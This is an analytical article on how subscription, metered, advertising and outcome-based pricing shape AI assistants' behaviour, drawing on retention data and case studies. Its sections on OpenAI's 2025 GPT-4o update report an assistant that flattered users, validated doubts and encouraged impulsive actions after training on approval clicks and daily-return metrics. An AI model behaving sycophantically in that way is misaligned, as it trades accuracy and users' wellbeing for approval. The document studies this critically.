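# Subscription Versus Outcome-Based Pricing and the Incentives They Give AI Assistants

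## How does the way an AI assistant is paid for reach its behaviour?

An AI assistant is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude, that answers requests in ordinary language and can carry out tasks such as writing software. Each answer uses computing time, which costs the provider (the company that builds or sells the assistant and collects the revenue) money. With most older software, such as a spreadsheet program, an additional user cost the maker almost nothing. AI providers recover their computing costs through monthly fees, usage charges, advertising and, in a few lines of business, fees for results. Economists have studied for decades how such payment rules change the work of doctors, employment agencies and salespeople. There is much less direct evidence on the newer questions of whether these rules also change the work of AI assistants and whether users would do better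 paying for results than for a subscription.

### One request, four ways to earn from it

Suppose a user has slept badly for weeks and asks an AI assistant for help. A good answer would probably cover stress, habits, caffeine and medication, and might end by recommending a doctor. How much the provider earns from that answer depends on the pricing model.

Under a flat subscription, the user pays a fixed fee per period regardless of use, often up to a usage limit. At $20 a month, for example, the provider earns nothing extra for each answer, and a long, careful reply costs it more than a short one. It collects another $20 next month only if the user stays, so it has an incentive to keep them subscribed.

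Under metered pricing, customers pay per unit consumed, usually per token, a fragment of text that a model reads or writes. When OpenAI launched its GPT-5 model in August 2025, OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, listed it at $1.25 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. At those prices, a 200-token question with a 1,000-token answer brings in about one cent. An answer three times as long brings in about three cents, whether or not the extra length helps the user.

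With advertising, someone other than the user pays. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think*, a post on the company's decision to keep Claude free of ads, uses the example of a sleepless user to argue that an ad-funded assistant also has to consider whether the conversation is a chance to sell something. Ads that only sit beside the answer still reward the provider for time spent and return visits. Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts, so it is defending its own business model, but the point about who pays holds regardless.

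Under outcome-based pricing, a provider is paid only when a defined result is recorded. For a user who can't sleep, someone would first have to define that result, which could be three nights of seven hours on a sleep tracker, a click on "this helped", or a week in which the user does not ask again. A user could click "this helped" without sleeping any better, or stop asking because they had given up. Results are easier to define in customer service, which is why companies there can charge per resolved support request.

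The payer is whoever hands over the money, often someone other than the user. An advertiser pays for the free chat, an employer for the office subscription, and a shop for the agent that handles its customers' complaints. The payment measure is the recorded quantity that triggers payment, such as a month elapsed, a token written, an ad shown or a request marked as resolved. It is distinct from the result the payer wants. Moral hazard is the temptation to skimp on effort or quality that the payer cannot observe. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) describe a user who asks for a summary of medical records and does not see whether the service uses a cheap model or an expensive one. They argue that a subscription can reward a provider for accepting lower quality to save money, while payment per token can reward wordiness.

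One company may face all of these rewards at once. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar (2026), lists consumer and team subscriptions, a free tier supported by ads and commerce, and usage-based charges for developers. She expects outcome-based pricing to follow in fields such as drug discovery.

### The channels from revenue to behaviour

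The way an assistant is paid for affects its answers through decisions that people at the provider make. This can happen even if the model has no information about how the provider earns money. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen treat assistants as if they pursued their providers' profits, either by design or because training instils that goal, and call this a useful model of behaviour. The channels below don't depend on that assumption.

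**Feedback in training.** After a model has learned from a large body of text, its developer usually trains it further by reinforcement learning. The model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes the higher-scoring kind more likely. The choice and weighting of those signals shape how the model behaves. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. This behaviour is an example of sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy or their interests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

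That process does not involve a price. A model trained on approval would tell the sleepless user whatever sleepless users tend to like, even with no representation of subscriptions or renewals. The commercial incentive acts earlier, when the provider decides what to reward, because a provider that depends on renewals has a reason to count approval as success. OpenAI does not mention revenue as a motive in its account. The episode is therefore good evidence that reward signals change behaviour, but only weak evidence about why a company chooses its signals.

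**Metrics that decide which version ships.** Before a launch, OpenAI gives a candidate model to a small number of users and looks at their ratings, preferences between paired answers and usage patterns. In April 2025, some of the company's expert testers thought a new version felt slightly off, but the trial users liked it and the launch checks included no test for sycophancy, so OpenAI released it. Release decisions can select for return visits even when commercial aims play no part in training. For example, a provider could train ten candidates purely on accuracy and then release the one whose users came back most often.

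**Product defaults.** Most people never change a setting, so whoever sets the default decides how the product behaves for most users. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, has an effort setting that governs how long the model reasons before it answers. On 4 March 2026 Anthropic lowered the default from high to medium. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says the company did this because at high effort the model sometimes thought for so long that the program looked frozen. Medium effort did slightly worse on internal tests but greatly reduced waiting and made users' quotas last longer. After users complained that the tool had become less intelligent, Anthropic added start-up notices and an effort selector, but most users stayed on medium. Fortune (2026) reported that subscribers to the Pro versions of the desktop app and of Cowork, a sister product, could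 not change the default.

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen read the episode as a gain in profit for the provider at the users' expense. That is possible, but the facts don't settle it. Lower effort reduces waiting, quota use and the provider's costs, so a wish to reduce any of the three could have motivated the change. Developers who pay by the token through Anthropic's API (the interface through which other software calls the model) saw no change, which is consistent with a cost motive but equally consistent with a product team adjusting its own product. Anthropic also traced the complaints to a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning and an instruction to write more briefly, neither of which is part of Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen's account. Anthropic reversed the decision on 7 April and gave Opus 4.7, then its newest model, a default higher than the original one.

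**Computing per answer.** The link between price and behaviour is easiest to see in how much computing each answer gets, because providers publish part of it. With GPT-5, OpenAI introduced a router, which sent each question either to a fast model or to a slower one that reasons at length. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 system card*, the router is continuously trained on users' preferences and on when they switch models, as well as on measured correctness. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the router raised the share of users who used reasoning models from under 1% to 7% among free users, and from 7% to 24% among subscribers to the $20 Plus plan. In December 2025 OpenAI removed the router for free users and those on Go, the cheapest paid plan, but kept it for Plus and the more expensive Pro.

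Accounts of the motive differ. OpenAI's release note, quoted by Gizmodo, gives the aim as "to maximize choice", and free users could still select reasoning by hand. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5 router rollback shows why AI requires unlearning old habits* relays a WIRED report in which an unnamed source said that the slow answers had reduced the number of daily active users. The article adds that reasoning models cost more to run. After the change, the sleepless user on a free plan got the fast, cheaper model unless they knew to select reasoning. The router had also been passing messages with signs of psychological distress to models better suited to them. OpenAI responded to that concern by saying that the new default model scored better on safety benchmarks.

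By autumn 2026, a ChatGPT user's plan largely determined which model they got. OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) for 7 October assign GPT-6 Sol to paying users from Plus upwards and GPT-6 Luna to Free and Go, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT* describes the previous Luna as the fastest and lowest-cost model of its family. Plus includes two levels of extended thinking; the highest levels need a Pro, Business or Enterprise plan. A subscriber at $200 a month who uses up the weekly allowance for the best model drops automatically to an older one at medium effort. Everyday text chat on the free plan has had no limit since August, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Drops ChatGPT Limits for Free Users and Upgrades Paid Tiers* (2026) reported. OpenAI therefore limits expensive answers but not cheap ones. The limits tighten for some people this December, when advanced reasoning, ChatGPT's Work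 agent and its programming tool Codex start to share one allowance on paid plans, so someone who uses it on code will have less left for a careful answer about sleep. *ChatGPT即将到来的大更新，为何让老用户集体破防* (2026), from the Chinese technology site ifanr, mentions subscribers who are thinking of cancelling.

The plans also affect one another. *Monetizing Intelligence* (Ji, Xu and Feng, 2026) presents a mathematical model of a monopoly provider that sets quality, advertising and price together for every plan. Quality here covers the choice of model, the reasoning effort and the usage allowance. In the model, a better middle plan encourages premium subscribers to downgrade, so the provider has a reason to limit that plan's quality. When some plans carry advertising, the middle plans are worse than under subscriptions alone, and the provider can charge more for an ad-free plan that has not improved. This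 theoretical result assumes a single seller, but it shows how the quality of a user's answers can depend on the price of a plan they don't use.

### What can weaken the link

A provider with competitors has less room to profit at its users' expense than a monopoly does. *An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* (2026) models a provider that decides, query by query, whether to attach an ad, while users can leave for a competitor at any point. In this model, repeated ads erode retention and ad-free answers build later demand for subscriptions, so showing too many ads now reduces later revenue. This kind of competition discourages practices that users can notice. It does much less to prevent answers that are shallower than they could have been, because users never see the better version.

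Reputation has the same limit. Concern for it led OpenAI to begin withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o on 28 April, three days after completing the rollout, and led Anthropic to change Claude Code's effort setting within about five weeks. Programmers are unusually well placed to complain because they can run the code and see that it fails. Even so, Anthropic at first had trouble telling their reports from ordinary variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor its own staff's use reproduced the problem. A person with insomnia who gets a mediocre answer has far less evidence that the answer is poor.

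A law can remove a financial incentive. Ji and colleagues cite the Youth AI Privacy Act, a bill that US Senator Edward Markey introduced in 2026, which would ban chatbot advertising to minors. If it passed, a provider could no longer earn anything by steering a sleepless fifteen-year-old towards a supplement.

Doctors answer to licensing boards and codes of ethics however they charge, and these professional norms partly limit how payment affects their behaviour. The nearest equivalent for an assistant is a document that the provider writes for itself. OpenAI's Model Spec already discouraged sycophancy when the April 2025 update went out. Afterwards OpenAI committed to treating behavioural faults as grounds for blocking a launch even when user trials look good, which gives weight to the norm in a decision where OpenAI had previously put a metric first.

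### Which pricing models are in use

The best public count comes from Gupta (2026), who coded pricing pages as they stood on 16 and 17 September 2026 for *From Tokens to Credits to Outcomes*. His core sample is the Forbes AI 50, a list of prominent AI companies, which gives 52 product rows because OpenAI and Anthropic each count twice, once for the consumer app and once for the API. Gupta classified each row by the pricing of the plan that a typical self-service customer buys.

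Of the 52 rows, 29 had a visible pricing model. Sixteen of those (55%) were subscriptions with a usage quota, seven were purely metered, two sold prepaid credits, two charged a fee per user plus usage, and one charged only a fee per user. The remaining product, Sierra, sells customer-service agents. It was the only one of the 52 with outcome-based pricing, and it publishes no rates. Gupta also looked at nine products chosen for their unusual pricing, and the three with outcome-based pricing also sell into customer service.

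The 55% figure depends on how hybrid plans are classified. Other defensible classifications put it between 41% and 65%, with quota subscriptions still the largest group. Gupta designed the categories and did the main coding alone. A second coder checked 15 of the 75 rows in the full dataset, which also covers cloud platforms, and agreed on the pricing type for 8 of the 11 rows that had one. Gupta works at Stripe, a payments and billing company, and left it out of the sample.

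The bigger gap is the 23 rows with no published price. In twelve of them, the seller invites visitors to book a demonstration or contact sales. Contracts negotiated that way could well include payment for results, so the count of one outcome-priced product covers only public offers and may understate what businesses sign. Advertising is missing because Gupta coded what customers pay. ChatGPT's consumer app therefore appears as a subscription with a quota, although by the end of August its ads were bringing in revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year.

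## What does a flat subscription reward?

Under a flat subscription, the provider collects the same fee whether its answers are excellent or mediocre. Its profit therefore depends on how long each subscriber stays and how much computing they use.

### The profit from one subscriber

The profit is the fee times the expected number of months, minus the cost of serving the subscriber over those months. Call the monthly fee p, the monthly cost of serving c, and the chance of renewal in any given month r. If r stays the same from month to month, the average subscriber pays for 1/(1 − r) months, and the expected profit is

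(p − c) / (1 − r).

Suppose the fee is $20 a month, serving each subscriber costs $15 a month, and eleven subscribers in twelve renew each month. The average subscriber then stays for twelve months and brings in a profit of $5 a month, or $60 in all. A renewal is also worth $60, because a subscriber who renews makes another twelve payments on average.

The provider can increase its profit by raising r or lowering c, but these aims conflict whenever a better answer costs more. Suppose a more careful reply to the user with insomnia costs an extra $0.10 in computing and raises the chance of renewal by 0.1 percentage points. The expected return is 0.001 × $60, or $0.06. The provider would lose $0.04 by giving the better answer, so it won't do so if it only wants profit. To break even, it would need the answer to raise the chance of renewal by about 0.17 percentage points.

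This calculation leaves out how much the user gains. If the careful reply saves the user from buying a useless $40 supplement, it is worth more than ten cents to them. But the provider gains from that benefit only if it makes the user more likely to renew, and someone who never learns that the supplement was useless has no reason to consider it when deciding whether to renew. The provider also gains from a cut that saves ten cents per answer if it lowers the renewal rate by less than 0.17 percentage points.

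A provider can only charge $20 a month if it limits the computing spent on answers. If every answer got another ten cents of computing, a subscriber who asks 300 questions a month would cost an extra $30, which is more than the whole fee. So an answer that falls short of the model's best isn't in itself evidence of bad faith.

### The case for a flat fee

Under a flat subscription, the user pays, so the assistant's answers don't have to serve an advertiser. The user can also cancel at the end of the month. Renewal is a crude measure of quality, but it reflects everything the user noticed, including tone, reliability and whether the advice worked. The provider and the user don't need a contract defining a good result for each request, even if the user asks about sleep, taxes and a broken spreadsheet in the same week.

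The other big advantage of a flat fee is that it discourages padding, because the provider pays for the extra length itself. Subscribers can also ask a follow-up question or start again without paying more. Metered users can spend more than they expect. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen mention colleagues who spent their research budgets at an alarming rate and a student who accidentally used up a whole course's token budget. A flat fee moves that risk to the provider, which knows much more about what an answer costs.

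The incentive to cut costs can also help users. If a provider can produce the same answer with half the computing, it keeps the saving, and competition may force it to pass some of that on through lower prices or higher usage limits. Capitation, which pays doctors a fixed sum per patient, relies on the same incentive and carries a similar risk that patients will be undertreated.

All of this assumes that subscribers can judge what they get and that they leave if they are dissatisfied. Both assumptions are doubtful, and there is good evidence against the second from other subscription businesses.

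### Subscribers who stay without deciding to

Billing records look the same for a satisfied subscriber and one who has forgotten about the subscription. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, tell them apart by looking at what happens when a subscriber's payment card expires or gets lost. The subscriber usually has to enter new card details, so doing nothing now ends the subscription instead of extending it. If people had been paying deliberately, few should drop out at that moment.

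Retention fell by an average of 8 percentage points a month in the two months around a card replacement, against 2 points in other months. The data came from a large US card network and covered about 635,000 subscriptions to ten big services, in categories that included entertainment, home security and newspapers. Spending on groceries and petrol on the same accounts returned fully to its old level, which suggests that the cards were back in normal use and that the drop did not happen just because people used the new card less or moved their subscriptions to a different one.

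To estimate the effect on revenue, Einav and colleagues fitted two models. In one, subscribers are inattentive and consider the subscription only in some months (18% of months on average, ranging from about 4% to 50% across the services). In the other, they are attentive but find cancelling a nuisance. The researchers then compared each service's revenue with what it would earn if nothing hindered cancelling. Inattention raised revenue by 87% on average, and the nuisance of cancelling raised it by 120%, which they summarize as a rough doubling of revenue. The gains varied widely between services. Under inattention, one service gained 14% and another 230%.

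The estimate that revenue doubles assumes no change in who signed up or what they paid. But some people foresee their own inertia and may not subscribe, so the true gain to sellers is probably smaller. Einav and colleagues cite a field experiment at a European newspaper in which fewer people subscribed when the contract renewed automatically. In their models, requiring subscribers to choose again every six months would remove a little under half of the extra revenue.

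Gym members make a related mistake when they sign up. *Paying Not to Go to the Gym* (2006), by DellaVigna and Malmendier, follows 7,752 members of three US health clubs. Those who chose a flat fee of more than $70 a month went about 4.3 times a month, so they paid over $17 a visit when a ten-visit pass cost $10 a visit. Members expected to go 9.5 times a month but went 4.17 times. They cancelled an average of 2.31 full months after their last visit.

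The card results carry over to AI only if a fair number of people are paying for an assistant that is no longer worth the fee to them. That seems unlikely for daily users but much more plausible for people who subscribed for one project and now ask only the occasional everyday question, particularly since ChatGPT's free plan removed its limit on everyday chat. They could cancel and lose little, but no event prompts them to check whether they still need the subscription. The card data end in December 2021, before ChatGPT existed, so they can't show how common this is.

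The gym result applies to AI subscriptions only if subscribers overestimate their use and have a cheaper way to pay. At GPT-5's launch price, a short question with a 1,000-token answer cost about one cent, so $20 bought roughly 1,950 answers, or 65 a day, and few people ask that many questions. This comparison makes metered pricing look better than it is, because long conversations and reasoning use many more tokens and the price doesn't include the ChatGPT app. Still, a light user on a $20 plan, much like the gym member who goes once a week, could spend less by paying per use.

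Under the formula, inertia doesn't necessarily make providers careless about quality. Suppose subscribers think about cancelling in only one month out of five, rather than every month. A better answer then influences this month's renewal a fifth as often, but each renewal is worth five times as much because people stay five times as long. If the chance of cancelling is the same in every month when they do think about it, the two effects offset each other. Idle subscribers, however, pay the full fee, cost almost nothing to serve and see no answers, so the provider has no financial reason to remind them that they are still paying.

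### How long AI subscribers stay

The most recent figures come from a panel of email receipts, reported in YipitData's *ChatGPT Subscribers Paying for Claude Had Lower Retention* (2026). Of Americans who paid for ChatGPT but not Claude at the end of December 2025, 80.4% were still paying for ChatGPT six months later, compared with 72.5% of those who paid for both. By then, 24.7% of those who had paid for both were paying only for Claude, and 5.0% only for ChatGPT.

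At a constant monthly rate, 80.4% after six months means that about 96.4% of subscribers renew each month and that the average stay is 28 months. With the same assumed margin of $5 a month, a renewal is then worth $140 instead of $60, and the careful ten-cent answer returns 14 cents, so it is now worth giving. At the dual subscribers' rate, it returns just under the ten cents it costs. Whether the careful answer is profitable in this example therefore depends heavily on retention, and a provider whose customers stay longer can profitably spend more on each answer. This assumes that the better answer affects renewal equally in both groups. People who already pay for a competitor can compare the two and switch easily, so quality may well matter more to whether they renew.

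These retention figures are probably too high. For subscriptions bought directly, YipitData counted a customer as active for up to 400 days unless it saw a cancellation, and it warns that it may miss some cancellations. The gap between the two groups may also have little to do with the assistants' answers. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that many users moved from ChatGPT to Claude in the same months to support Anthropic's stand against the US Department of Defense.

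An earlier figure from Earnest Analytics put ChatGPT Plus's retention at 71% after six months, the highest of any AI subscription service, according to PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Plus Has Top Retention Rate Among AI Subscription Services* (2025). The two sources may count subscribers differently, so they don't establish that retention rose. Retention is much lower for AI apps as a whole. RevenueCat's report on subscription apps, quoted in Entrepreneur Loop's *OpenAI's Revenue Miss Is a Warning Shot for Every AI Startup*, gives annual subscriber retention of 21.1% for AI apps and 30.7% for others. Inertia does not seem to keep people subscribed to a typical AI app, whatever its effect on newspaper and home security subscriptions. ChatGPT's high retention could reflect either satisfaction or forgetfulness, and a study of card replacements would help to distinguish the two.

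### Limits on the heaviest users

A gym can sell a flat fee because one more visit costs it very little, but an AI provider's costs rise noticeably with use. In July 2025 Anthropic announced weekly limits on its Pro and Max subscriptions, in a message quoted by Willison (2025). Some customers were running Claude Code around the clock, and one had consumed "tens of thousands in model usage on a $200 plan". Even if that figure is at list price, well above Anthropic's own cost, it would take the fees of many light users to cover that one customer.

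Anthropic expected the limits to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. The limits started on 28 August and added to existing ones that reset every five hours. VentureBeat reported that developers objected that the company was punishing many people for the excesses of a few.

A published usage limit is one of the more honest ways for a provider to control cost, because subscribers can see it, compare it with a competitor's and decide whether the plan is still worth the money. Providers can also save money by using less computing per answer, but that is much harder for subscribers to spot. However, a limit makes a flat subscription more like paying per question, because subscribers close to their weekly allowance have to ration their questions.

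Visible limits also give customers something definite to complain about. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI announced a change to the allowances on its $200 Pro plan, with the price unchanged, and emailed the subscribers affected. A month later it dropped the planned reduction. According to its release notes for 29 October, people already on the higher allowance for its Work agent and Codex would keep it, and those on the lower one would get twice as much. OpenAI gave no reason for the reversal in the notes. Unhappy subscribers, cheaper computing and competition from Anthropic are all possible explanations.

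Anthropic moved large enterprises from flat fees to fully usage-based pricing in 2026, according to Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026).

### Skimping, or the speed that users prefer?

AI answers that are cheaper to produce are usually also faster. A provider that cuts the computing per answer may be saving money by giving users worse answers, or it may be serving people who would rather not wait. Skimping can reasonably be defined as using less computing on an answer than subscribers would choose at the same price if they could see both answers and knew how long each took.

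OpenAI's router, which picked a fast or a slow model for each question, shows how hard the two are to separate. *GPT-5's model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2025) blames the router for the revolt that followed its launch in August 2025. Sam Altman said the router had broken for part of a day, which made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (also quoted in Willison, 2025). He promised Plus subscribers double the usage limits and the option to keep GPT-4o. Users could soon choose a mode manually as well, as described in The Decoder's *ChatGPT users can now toggle Auto, Fast, and Thinking modes*.

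The router sent many more people to the slow, expensive models, and in December OpenAI withdrew it for free users and for Go, which then cost $5 a month. This is roughly what the formula predicts, since OpenAI kept the router for the plans where a renewal was worth most. A Go subscriber brought in a quarter of what a Plus subscriber did. OpenAI did not begin testing ads until February 2026, so in December it could earn money from a slow answer to a free user only if the answer encouraged an upgrade. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs* attributes the change to cost-cutting and predicts that many free users will never check which model they are using.

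OpenAI said feedback showed that free and Go users preferred the standard chat experience. It told WIRED that it might bring the router back for them once the technology improved, according to The Decoder. An unnamed source's claim that slow answers had reduced the number of daily users supports this explanation, because free users who leave presumably do so over something they dislike. The tiny share of users who had manually chosen reasoning before August is much weaker evidence, since most users don't know they can choose between models. Cost and users' impatience both favoured removing the router, so we can't tell from the decision alone which of them drove it.

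On 10 January 2026, OpenAI reduced the thinking time of the Standard and Light settings for its GPT-5.2 Thinking model, saying that users preferred faster responses. The same update also reduced the Extended setting, which is for people who want the model to take longer. A preference for speed couldn't justify that cut, and OpenAI says it was unintentional. It restored Extended on 4 February, a day after a further small cut to Standard. For 25 days, subscribers who had chosen Extended got less thinking than before at the same price. A mistake is a believable explanation, but the episode shows that a reduction in computing can last for weeks even when it affects the users most likely to care.

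The dispute over Claude Code's lower default effort in spring 2026 offers more evidence. In *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, Hallie (2026) explains that effort governs how many files Claude reads, which tools it uses and how many steps it takes before checking back, as well as how long it thinks. Hallie also advises users to start with the defaults, which makes the choice of default matter more.

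The most widely shared complaint was an analysis that appeared to come from Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chipmaker AMD. It found that, starting in late February, Claude tended to edit almost immediately instead of reading several files first, and made more mistakes. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that she had probably misread part of the data, because Anthropic had hidden the model's reasoning without reducing it. Nolan also quotes a Microsoft researcher who found the tool sloppy even at maximum effort, a problem that the lower default effort setting can't explain.

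Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power, which was reasonable given that the company had suffered outages and tightened limits at peak hours. Axios reports that Anthropic denied any link between the default and a shortage of computing power. Cherny said users had complained that Claude used too many tokens per task. Using fewer tokens helps subscribers stay within their quota, though this benefit exists only because Anthropic set the quota.

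The best clue to the motive is that the lower default also applied to customers who paid by the token. Developers who call the model directly through the API saw no change, but some customers use an API key to run Claude Code. On 7 April, Anthropic raised the default from medium back to high for "API-key, Bedrock/Vertex/Foundry, Team, and Enterprise users", according to Claude Code's list of changes, as quoted in AI Tool Briefing's *Claude's Hidden Performance Cut*. (Bedrock, Vertex and Foundry are the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.) Lower effort reduced Anthropic's revenue from customers who paid by the token, which counts against the theory that it was skimping on flat-fee subscribers in particular, though a general shortage of computing power could still explain the change.

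The same line is also evidence for the opposite conclusion, because it omits Pro and Max, the individual subscriptions, where extra effort costs Anthropic money and brings in no extra revenue. Anthropic's account, published later in April, dates the reversal to 7 April without separating Pro and Max from the other plans, and says all users now have high effort or above by default.

Whatever the motive, Anthropic called the lower default "the wrong tradeoff", because users had said they would rather start with higher intelligence and choose lower effort for simple tasks. By the definition above, those users were getting too little. Most people had stayed on medium, but that could be either because they were content with it or because people tend not to change defaults.

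Speed has value of its own, and some customers may be paying for it. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced a $500-a-month plan that lets subscribers run GPT-6 Astra on a faster service tier called Ultrafast. The plan also has the largest usage allowance of the Pro plans, so its price doesn't show what speed alone is worth. A provider could test this more directly by asking users to choose between quick and slow answers twice, first with the same delay for both and then with the real waiting times. Users who chose the slow answers in the first round but the fast ones in the second would be knowingly choosing speed. If users chose the slow answers both times, a provider that made fast answers the default would be skimping.

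## Do subscriptions remove the pull towards engagement?

A flat fee gives a provider no reason to keep a user talking for hours, because every extra answer costs the provider money, but it does give the provider a reason to want that user back next month. OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (August 2025) makes much the same distinction. The company wrote that it cared less about time spent or clicks than about whether people left having done what they came for. But it did track whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, because it took a return visit as a sign that ChatGPT was useful. It said its goals were aligned with its users' goals because people whom ChatGPT really helps will subscribe "for the long haul".

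ChatGPT carried no ads at the time, so this was a defence of subscriptions on their own merits.

### Long sessions and daily habits

Engagement covers both how long people keep using a product and how often they use it, and a flat fee gives the provider very different incentives for each. In the earlier example, a subscriber pays $20 a month, costs $15 to serve and has an eleven-in-twelve chance of renewing each month, so the expected profit is $60. Suppose the subscriber starts talking to the assistant for an hour every night and gets 40 short answers at about one cent each. That adds $12 a month to the provider's costs. The monthly profit of $5 becomes a loss of $7, and keeping the subscriber longer increases the total loss.

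Suppose instead that the subscriber asks for five short answers a day, which adds $1.50 a month in costs. If the habit raises the chance of renewal from 91.7% to 95%, the expected profit becomes $3.50 / 0.05, or $70. The provider gains $10 from the habit, whether the user sleeps better or only receives sympathy.

So OpenAI rejected time spent as a measure, which a flat fee already discourages, and kept return visits, which a flat fee rewards. The statement may still be sincere. People return to things that help them, and return visits are probably a better sign of quality than minutes on a screen. But people also return to things that flatter them, and the return rate can't be used to distinguish the two.

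The argument also leaves out most of ChatGPT's users, who don't subscribe. OpenAI announced in December 2026 that it had passed 100 million paying users, according to *OpenAI被困在增长里* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. ChatGPT had more than a billion weekly users by the end of August. Before ChatGPT had ads, OpenAI benefited from free users' visits mainly because regular users might upgrade and a growing audience helped it raise money.

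### GPT-4o and the return rate

OpenAI had released the sycophantic update to GPT-4o a little over three months before it made this argument. It has confirmed that it trained the update partly on thumbs-up clicks and put trial users' approval ahead of its expert testers' doubts. Its automated tests of behaviour had also looked good. Staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but OpenAI had not told its hands-on testers to look for it. Some of those testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users.

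Two days after the rollout finished, OpenAI could see problems with the model's behavior. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. The full withdrawal began the next day and took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first explanation, quoted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. If that is right, the episode partly supports subscriptions. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about one answer, whereas a renewal comes weeks later, when the user may have grown tired of compliments or found that the advice was bad. A company that cared only about long-term renewals might have rejected the update.

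Reporting from inside OpenAI casts some doubt on this reading. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, published in the New York Times, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some spoke with the company's approval and others anonymously. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, said on the record that OpenAI had hired an audience measurement company in early 2023 to track how often people used the product, and that this was controversial at the time. By April 2025, according to the article, the share of people returning daily or weekly had become an important measure for Turley's team.

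Engineers had made many versions of the update, and OpenAI tried a handful on users in A/B tests, in which different groups get different versions. The most important claim comes from four unnamed employees, who said that users preferred the responses of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. A member of the Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said the team had found HH too eager to keep the conversation going and over the top in its praise. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the problem, but OpenAI still released HH.

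These accounts are consistent. OpenAI has said that it launched the update because of "positive signals" from trial users, and that its A/B tests look at usage patterns as well as ratings. It has not said that HH raised daily returns or that such a rise decided the launch. In July 2025, Georgetown Law asked who had authorized the release, which benchmarks OpenAI used and what result a model needed to pass. The later reporting answers only part of this. But if the four employees are right, the flattering model had done better in April on the metric that OpenAI defended in August as a sign of usefulness.

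Withdrawing HH did not end the problem, because OpenAI went back to GG, a version from late March that was among "the last couple of" updates Sam Altman had described in his post as too sycophantic. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI didn't want to lose GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. ChatGPT's default model became clearly less validating only with GPT-5 in August. The reporters found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases show what was at stake in the choice of a default, but not how often a chatbot causes a crisis, since some people among hundreds of millions of users would have had one anyway.

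GPT-5 brought the commercial pressure back. In October 2025, again according to four employees with access to the company's Slack, Turley declared a "Code Orange", telling staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year, even though ChatGPT still had no ads. OpenAI's later withdrawal of its router for free users, which an unnamed source linked to a fall in daily users, is consistent with this focus on daily use.

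Some of the pressure came from paying customers. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, users complained that the new model was colder, and Altman promised Plus subscribers the option to keep the old one. OpenAI later scheduled GPT-4o's retirement for 13 February 2026, and users protested again. Fortune (2026) reported that roughly 100,000 people, or 0.1% of daily users, still used it every day. Even if they all paid $20 a month and all cancelled, OpenAI would have lost only $2 million a month. The retirement shows that OpenAI was willing to disappoint attached subscribers when there were few of them, which is weak evidence about what it would do if there were many.

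### Heavy use

OpenAI has also studied whether frequent use is good for people. In autumn 2024, its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) analysed survey responses from more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use it daily. Voice mode made no difference, though the researchers had expected it to. The people who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This is a correlation, and lonely or distressed people may simply turn to a chatbot more often, but it weakens the case for treating frequent use as evidence of benefit.

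The researchers considered reminding people in very long sessions to take a break. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the researchers weren't sure how hard to push the product team for this, and that three employees said some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. OpenAI dropped the idea for months, then introduced the reminders on 4 August 2025, the day it published its statement about not measuring success by time spent. Long sessions cost OpenAI money, so a flat fee should have made the reminders easy to approve. The delay suggests that the people who made the decision weren't feeling the financial incentive, or that they cared more about keeping users happy.

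Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, is an example of users paying directly for attachment. It ran on OpenAI's technology in 2020, and troubling signs of dependence appeared when it began charging for erotic messages. Steven Adler, who then worked on safety at OpenAI, recalled users writing on forums that they needed their companions to manage depression and suicidal feelings. None of this required advertisers, since someone paying for a relationship will pay more reliably the more they need it. OpenAI and Replika parted ways, and in 2021 OpenAI barred developers from using its tools for adult content.

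### Do people prefer to be flattered?

The worry about subscriptions depends on whether users are more likely to return to a sycophantic assistant. Some evidence suggests that human judgments favour sycophancy. Georgetown Law describes a 2023 Anthropic study of preference models, which are programs trained to predict which of two answers people will like better. The models often rated a well-written answer that affirmed a common misconception above a more accurate one. Developers use these models to score responses in training, so a bias towards agreement can pass into the assistant without anyone intending it.

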